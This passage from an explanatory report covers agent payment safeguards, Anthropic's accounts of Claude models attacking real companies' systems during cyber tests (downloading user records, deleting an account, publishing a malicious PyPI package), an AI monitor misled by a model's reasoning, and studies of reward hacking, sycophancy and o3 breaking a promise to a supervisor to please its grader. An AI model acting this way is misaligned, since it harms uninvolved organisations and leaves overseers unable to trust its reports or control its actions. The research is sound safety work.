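As a compromise, FIDES allows the quarantined model to read the invoice and answer only yes or no to a question, such as whether the invoice matches an order in the company's records. The agent would then take the amount and account from those records. A yes or no can't contain a hidden instruction, so the company may decide to let it influence a payment. But an attacker could still cause a wrong payment by turning a no into a yes, so this is safe only if the records themselves limit what the agent can pay.

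### Signed payment mandates

A bank that receives a payment request from an agent can't see the labels inside the agent's software. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, gives shops and banks cryptographically signed records called mandates. In the original design, an intent mandate is used for purchases made while the user is away. It records what the user asked the agent to buy, with limits such as a maximum price. A cart mandate records the exact items and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The signatures reveal any later change to a mandate.

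Mastercard announced a related system, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It links the customer's identity, the customer's instructions and the resulting transaction in a tamper-resistant record, and each company sees only the parts it needs. If a customer disputes a purchase, the bank can check separately who gave the instruction, what it allowed and what the agent bought, none of which a single trust score for the agent would show.

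"Intent" in these systems means the user's recorded instruction, not the reason behind it. If the director orders the payment in return for a private commission from the printer, her mandate is still valid. A limit of £9,000 would stop an agent that misread an invoice from paying £84,000. But if the director herself types £84,000 into the mandate by mistake, the signature only proves that the mistake was hers.

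### False content and unwise decisions

Labels also can't show whether a statement is accurate, because they record only where it came from and what it may influence. For example, a trusted supplier can send a wrong total while a stranger's web page can be accurate. In one example from Costa and colleagues, an email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent then sends it to the person the user named, without breaking its rule about who may influence the call.

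Hiding data from a model can make its decision worse. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions, so the model saw only dates and amounts. The agent treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success and the action broke no rule, even though the agent had not looked at the payment's description, the information most likely to explain it.

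### Permission inside a test

An agent may have permission to attack one system and be able to reach many others. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September and examined the first three in detail. In each test, the instructions described a fictional target and a secret to find there, but didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack. They also stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, which was wrong because of a configuration error.

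Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its intended target and searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Its written reasoning described the website as real. When researchers paused copies of the run and asked the model about its situation, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. When they asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not.

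The researchers also reran part of the attack with different evidence added:

| Added evidence | How often the model acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the target's system prohibiting access | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that, but evidence about permission made a large difference. After the notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything. The notice came from the target's own system, so it would have no authority as an order under OpenAI's ranking, but it gave the model the information it needed about who had permission. Anthropic used AI models to grade many of these results and considers the comparisons more reliable than the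 individual percentages.

Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Extra signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be real but didn't significantly change its actions. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only after researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet.

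A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task also worked, but not for long. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed. This is a good reason to check permissions outside the model before every action, as FIDES does. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented the incidents.

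A written rule might not have been enough. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume that their actions have real effects, even in what looks like a test, unless they are explicitly told otherwise. The instructions in Anthropic's tests had explicitly told them otherwise. Deliberately giving a model internet access also does not authorize everything it does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had intentionally given it internet access.

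Mythos 5's claims about the simulation also misled an AI monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the PyPI attack, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the tool calls and their results. The monitor had treated the agent's own account as evidence that its actions were permitted. Anthropic's staff had similarly relied on Claude's account in July, when they described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it said.

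## Reward models trained on human preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so AI companies ask people to compare answers and then train their models on the choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reasons for people's choices are usually lost in the first of its three steps.

### From a choice to a reward

A rater reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to say why.

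The developer then fits a reward model, usually a language model modified to produce a single number for each answer. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The difference between two answers' rewards determines the probability the reward model gives to a rater preferring one over the other. Only this difference matters, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For each comparison in the data, the fitting procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The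 penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer had a one-point lead and 1.31 if the rejected answer had that lead. The procedure adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty.

In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result, where β is the strength of that penalty:

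new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

If β is 0.1, a lead of just 0.3 points makes an answer about 20 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before. A small error in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on behavior. Training also favors whichever answers the reward model overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the answers get worse at what the reward was meant to measure. A common example is a chatbot that writes needlessly long answers because its reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

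### What raters reward

A rater's choice can reflect several qualities at once, but patterns across many ratings can suggest which ones influenced it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people said they wanted with what they rewarded. The 1,396 people in the data first stated how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, helpfulness and safety. They then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same question, so the researchers could compare answers without differences between questions affecting the results.

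Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points when other measured features were equal. Relevance to the question added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI subtracted 2.1. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

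This doesn't prove that people reward padding, since longer answers may contain more information. The cautionary phrases were also a poor measure of how safe people thought an answer was. But people tended to describe longer answers as more factual, and their ratings don't show whether they had checked any facts. The scores did reflect stated priorities to some extent, since people who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. A reward model trained on such ratings learns about both these qualities and length.

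### How unrecorded reasons combine

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

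The rule can have surprising results. Suppose raters compare three answers to a medical question. A is correct but curt, B is warm but wrong, and C is a clumsier version of B. Raters make 60% of their choices on accuracy, which ranks the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% on warmth, which ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
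| A: correct, curt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: wrong, warm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: clumsier B | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most choices are about accuracy, and A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. But because B always beats C, fitting the formula to these figures gives B a reward about 0.31 points higher than A's. The reward model would then predict that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, although they did so only 40% of the time in the data. Without C, A would get the higher reward. The reward for a correct answer can therefore depend on which bad answers are in the data.

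Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. The high-income users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. For a minority, the information could decide whether they can afford college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less because most users prefer answers without it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

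The merging can also be harmless. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model will still rank the answers by their average benefit. The merging causes problems when the hidden reasons favor different answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a conflict using a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then used prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training to check how often each model rewarded a harmful answer more than a safe one.

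| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so training on one property alone was not enough. In the combined model, an answer's helpfulness could make up for its harm, and the harmful answer scored higher a quarter of the time.

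A developer could train the two models separately and combine them with an explicit rule, but only if someone had recorded which question each rater was answering. For data without that record, Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer. A wide range is a sign that raters were judging by different standards. In one version, using the low end of the range instead of the average cut the share of harmful answers that scored higher than the alternative from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The range doesn't identify the conflicting standards, so someone still has to read the answers to find out what they are.

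### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Problems of this kind reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This habit of telling people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company chooses how much weight each signal gets. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up is another mixed label, because users sometimes give it to an answer for agreeing with them.

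The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and three points higher on user feedback. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer comes out behind:

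0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2

With weights of 70% and 30%, it comes out ahead:

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2

Neither signal has changed its opinion of the answer, but training now pushes the model toward flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by agreeing with people would have done well in this test.

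OpenAI also had experts talk with the model before launch. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no launch test that measured it. It launched the model based on favorable numbers despite the vague unease of a few testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

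The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

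OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. Earlier research had found that some kinds of sycophancy grow during preference training, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it was often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible. The paper proposes constraining training so that the model can't become more likely to agree with the user's opinions, but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

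### When fixing one fault creates another

If a reward model favors long answers, the obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using a widely available reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the language model four times at each setting from different random starting points.

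| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers, as intended, but the model also became less accurate and more confident, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the fix had worked. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which means the penalty caused the damage.

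Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to the reward model also giving higher scores to confident answers, so when length no longer raised the score, training increased confidence further. Part of the effect may simply come from brevity, since expressions of doubt take up words and a model trained to be brief will drop some of them. Under either explanation, correcting the length bias made overconfidence worse. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere.

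Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score from such a test can be used to reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They constructed four cases that used the same reward model, correction and test answers but started training from different language models. Every possible test score was identical in all four cases, even if the tester knew the true quality of every answer. After training, the correction had succeeded cleanly in the first case. In the second, it had improved the answers but strengthened a second bias. In the third, it had replaced one bias with another without improving the answers, and in the fourth, it had gone too far and made the answers worse.

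This is possible because training changes the model's answers. A correction can remove the link between length and reward in the test set, where the developer measured it, but leave a link in the answers the model writes after training. The proof shows that such failures can escape any fixed test, but it doesn't establish how often they happen. Fixed tests are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with how well the optimized models performed.

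Pooling test answers from different questions can also hide a length bias. The researchers re-examined a published method for removing this bias from five reward models. With all questions pooled, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot's training compares answers to the same question. When the researchers compared answers that way, they found that the four strongest reward models had come to favor shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

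Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published fixes for reward model biases, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. With five of them, the true quality of answers fell in at least one setting. Another 12 were reported to improve answers after training, but too few other biases were checked. The remaining 13 weren't tested for their effect on the trained model's quality. Some of the fixes may still have worked. To test one, a developer would have to train a model with and without it, then compare the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers, though a bias that wasn't measured could still have grown.

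### Siding with the grader

An AI model can also learn to aim for the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if it forms and acts on beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its work. Reward hacking is different because it is a way of getting a high score, and a model could learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult software tests, without being reward-seeking.

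A model's reward doesn't show whether the model is reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that tries to do what the developer wants will behave the same way as one that tries to win the grader's approval, and both will get the same score. Their different intentions show only when the grader's approval and the developer's wishes conflict.

Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research created a conflict between what a model's grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. They took snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership insisted on honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents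 because putting this information in a prompt might have led the model to suspect a test.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
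| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model was honest mainly when it believed the grader wanted honesty. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, its belief about what the grader wanted again made little difference for the early snapshot and a large difference for the late one. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training progressed. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and leadership, its behavior changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were simply better at absorbing the documents.

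The same method gave a similar result for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. After another organization trained a copy to cheat on software tests, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The o3 snapshots came from a single run and had not gone through safety training. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, not a reward model fitted to human choices. But the difficulty applies to any reward. OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions a model should follow includes developers and users but not graders, even though the grader decides the reward.

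### Reward models with several outputs

If merging causes these problems, one response is to build reward models that score several qualities separately. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced an early and influential example, ArmoRM, trained on ratings of 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They pointed out that recording only which of two answers rated higher loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

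ArmoRM still produces a single score. A small network sets the weight of each quality based on the question, so that safety can count more for a dangerous request than for a math problem. This network is called a gating layer, but the score is a weighted sum, not a gate in the sense used here.

Despite their separate names, most of the 19 scores were also highly correlated with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. Lamparth and colleagues later showed that a fixed dataset can't validate this kind of correction.

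ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two answers. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM's advantage was largest on difficult conversations (76.8 against 65.1) and on reasoning. The simpler Bradley–Terry model did slightly better on ordinary conversations.

Separate scores don't always have a clear meaning. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) describes a way to split ordinary preference data into independent components without separate ratings. The method produced up to 4,096 scores per answer. The researchers didn't check what each one measured, so an overseer would have thousands of scores without knowing which, if any, measured correctness.

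*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, offers the most direct comparison of a single reward with separate scores. Its reward model, SMORM, has two outputs that share the same underlying network. One produces a single reward and is trained on choices between responses. The other produces separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and is trained on detailed ratings.

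Training the two outputs jointly improved both. In one experiment with a small model, it raised the single reward's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0. In another, it raised the multi-quality output's score from 66.0 to 79.9. Joint training probably helps because it combines choices between answers, which are plentiful and cheap to collect, with scarcer detailed ratings that add information about why an answer is better, which the choices mostly lack.

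Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SMORM reduces reward hacking. They optimized a language model's answers for an ordinary single reward and for SMORM's reward, then scored the results with a larger reward model trained on much more data. With the single reward, the reward could keep rising while the larger model's scores fell, whereas with SMORM both rose together.

Simply adding a second, separately trained model was less reliable. It helped in one experiment, but in another the combination did worse than the single reward because there were too few detailed ratings to train a good multi-quality model. Splitting a score into parts can therefore make it worse if the parts are poorly measured.

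The most awkward finding for the case against one score is that SMORM's single output worked about as well alone as it did when averaged with the separate scores. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If *s* is the single reward and *m* is the average of the separate scores, then

m ≥ c × s − ε

where *c* and *ε* are constants that depend on the data. A high single reward guarantees a respectable average over the separate qualities, even if nobody looks at them. On this evidence, a developer who wants a good training signal may need separate ratings only while building the reward model, and can then use one number.

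The guarantee covers only the average, so an answer could meet it with excellent coherence and poor correctness. It also assumes that the separate ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the single reward. This assumption is reasonable for qualities that usually go together, such as coherence and helpfulness. It is least safe when qualities conflict, as they did when a reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answers more than half the time. None of SMORM's qualities concerns permission.

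The advantage of SMORM's single output also depended on people who had rated about 20,000 answers on each quality separately. If they had recorded only which answer they preferred, there would have been no data to train the second output. A company that trains on one number can therefore still use the separate ratings to build the next reward model and to check what the current one has been rewarding.

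## Rubric rewards added into one number

A rubric is a checklist of written criteria that a judge, usually another AI model, uses to mark each answer. It records reasons that are missing when a rater only chooses between two answers. For a parent's question about a feverish baby, the criteria might be that the answer explains when to go to hospital, asks the baby's age and mentions fluids. Developers use rubrics to train models on tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The judge marks each criterion separately, but training requires a single number, and the usual way of computing it lets an answer make up for failing important criteria by meeting easy ones.

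### From a checklist to a reward

The standard method is a normalized weighted sum. Let sᵢ be 1 if an answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the weight of that criterion. Then

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the reward can't go below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the fever rubric has ten criteria, each with a weight of 1. An answer that meets all but the one about going to hospital scores 0.9. An answer that gets the hospital advice right and meets five other criteria scores 0.6. Anyone who reads the individual verdicts can see which answer is more dangerous, but training uses only the totals. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this compression in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Very different answers can get the same score, and training then favors whichever kind is easiest to produce.

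Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either (*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2026). Suppose a judge gives graded scores, typically 0.9 when an answer meets one criterion and 0.1 when it doesn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another criterion. The judge correctly identifies which answers meet each criterion, yet the first moves the total four times as much. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this but produce many ties.

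### Higher scores for worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how training on a summed rubric affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions whose rubrics had about 20 to 30 criteria each. They scored its answers on two measures, each out of 100. Coverage was the score on detailed criteria written for each test question, like those used in training. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that practicing physicians had written and that training never used, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

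Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all this scoring, including both the gain and the loss. No doctor assessed the trained model's answers, though in a separate test the judge agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another. The researchers also had two AI judges compare answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answer 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time.

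The researchers could see the cause before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Rephrase the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

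Deleting the most important advice changed the reward about as much as rephrasing did. A model could therefore omit that advice, mention one more rubric item and get a higher reward. A correct decision about urgency adds as much to the total as a reminder to drink water, although the reminder is much easier to produce.

### Length, weights and the judge

Length alone does not seem to explain the model's low appropriateness score. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't prove that length is harmless. But models trained with other ways of combining the same criteria wrote longer answers than these and scored higher.

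Reweighting the criteria didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was then 25.3, slightly lower than before.

Changing the judge changed the size of the loss but not its direction. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall was 8 points instead of 28. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores overall but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

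A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning, so coverage reached just 28.4.

Training the model to imitate example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, the highest of any method, without using a reward in training. Coverage was about as high as with any of the reward methods. The model did worse on separate tests of medical and scientific knowledge. It also learned from different material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, the result suggests that a rubric can be safe for choosing among a few finished answers but unsafe as a target for hundreds of training steps.

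### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers' own remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group verdict = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each *q* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure reduces the whole group to 0. The reward is the weighted average of the group verdicts. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group however good the rest is.

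The table compares this with other ways of combining the criteria. The trained results are averages of three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
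| One large group, rewritten | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The questions and training method were also unchanged, so this is good evidence that summing the rewards caused part of the loss. ProRubric did slightly better and also had the highest coverage.

It is less clear that strict groups are the solution. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, the model recovered 38% of the loss, the same share as with ProRubric. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well. None of the successful methods has the judge score criteria separately and then add up the scores. A judge that reads the whole list can notice that an answer has failed at the main task, even though the judge returns only one number.

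Missing criteria may explain another part of the damage. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping had. The new item closely matches the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was likely. But the result supports an earlier explanation, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites, that the damage comes from rubrics that omit important faults. Combining the new item with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, so the two remedies help with partly different problems.

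None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds the groups together, so a model can make up for failing one stage by doing well on another, and extra material still raises the score. The ProRubric model's answers averaged 9,800 characters. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the ProRubric model's medical answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna usually had the opposite preference.

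Adding the rewards together did less harm outside medicine. On a separate set of general criteria for focus and relevance, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers couldn't explain. In science, grouping the rubric items in their original wording or giving one overall score recovered little of the loss, and only ProRubric's rewritten groups made a substantial difference.

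### Why training favors the easier reward

A rubric depends on a fallible judge, but Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied a case where each reward is accurate. Models get one reward for a correct answer and another for a desirable extra, such as brevity, and a program can check both. The paper proves that adding the two rewards can still destroy correctness.

Their model of training has two main actions, which we can think of as guessing and working the problem out. Guessing always earns the brevity reward and, with probability η, the correctness reward too. Working earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ, or nothing if it fails. A third action earns nothing and soon disappears.

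Let f(correct, brief) be the combined reward, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A rule is symmetric if it treats the two rewards alike, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1). The expected rewards are

guessing: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) f(0,1)

working: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) [ρ f(1,0) + (1 − ρ) f(0,0)]

The first terms are identical and cancel. Since f(0,1) equals f(1,0), subtracting the second line from the first leaves

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

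This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and earning one reward is better than earning none. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a payoff of 1 for a single reward, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. When the rewards are simply added, guessing earns 1.10 on average and working earns 1.01, because guessing always earns at least one reward, while working sometimes earns none. Yet guessing is correct 10% of the time, compared with 91% for working.

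Li and colleagues then proved that under GRPO, a common training method, guessing becomes more and more likely until the model does almost nothing else, whatever it did at the start. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. In one calculation, the model began by working 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Working became more common at first and guessing replaced it only later, so a developer who checked the model early would have seen correctness improving.

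The proof simplifies training by assuming only two rewards, both yes-or-no, one of which a model can always earn by guessing. It follows the average effect of each training step, without the random variation of real training, and omits the limits that developers often place on how far a model can change. It describes where training ends up, which can take a very long time to reach. Guessing counts as a failure only if the developer values a long correct answer more than a short wrong one.

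### Extra credit only for correct answers

To break the symmetry, Li and colleagues made the brevity reward conditional on correctness. If P is 1 for a correct answer and A is 1 for a brief one, the gated reward is

R = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. Using the same probabilities as before, guessing now earns 0.10 on average and working earns 0.505. They proved that under this rule training settles on working, from any starting point, as long as working sometimes succeeds and guessing sometimes fails.

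They tested the rules on Qwen3-4B with mathematics problems, counting an answer as brief if it had fewer than 200 tokens. Each score is the share of new problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Score | Average length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
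| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 |

With the equal sum, the model learned to write only a final number. In one example, a smaller model trained the same way was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21 and answered 1, but the correct answer is 4. Guessing still scored higher than the untrained model, probably because the untrained model often reached the 512-token limit before finishing its answer. Training with the gate produced answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, but the score was about five percentage points lower.

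Giving brevity a weight of only 10% didn't protect correctness because GRPO divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and two of them are short. If the brevity reward is 0.1, the short answers score 0.075 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each gets an advantage of 1.73. If the reward is only 0.001, both the difference and the standard deviation are a hundred times smaller, and the advantage is still 1.73. On problems where no answer is correct, a tiny brevity reward therefore has the same effect as a large one.

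In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave a faulty extra reward to any answer that was a negative number. The 10% weight was safe for Qwen3-4B, but for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, every weight they tried eventually made almost all its answers negative. A developer who had tuned the weight on Qwen3-4B could not have relied on it for Qwen3-1.7B.

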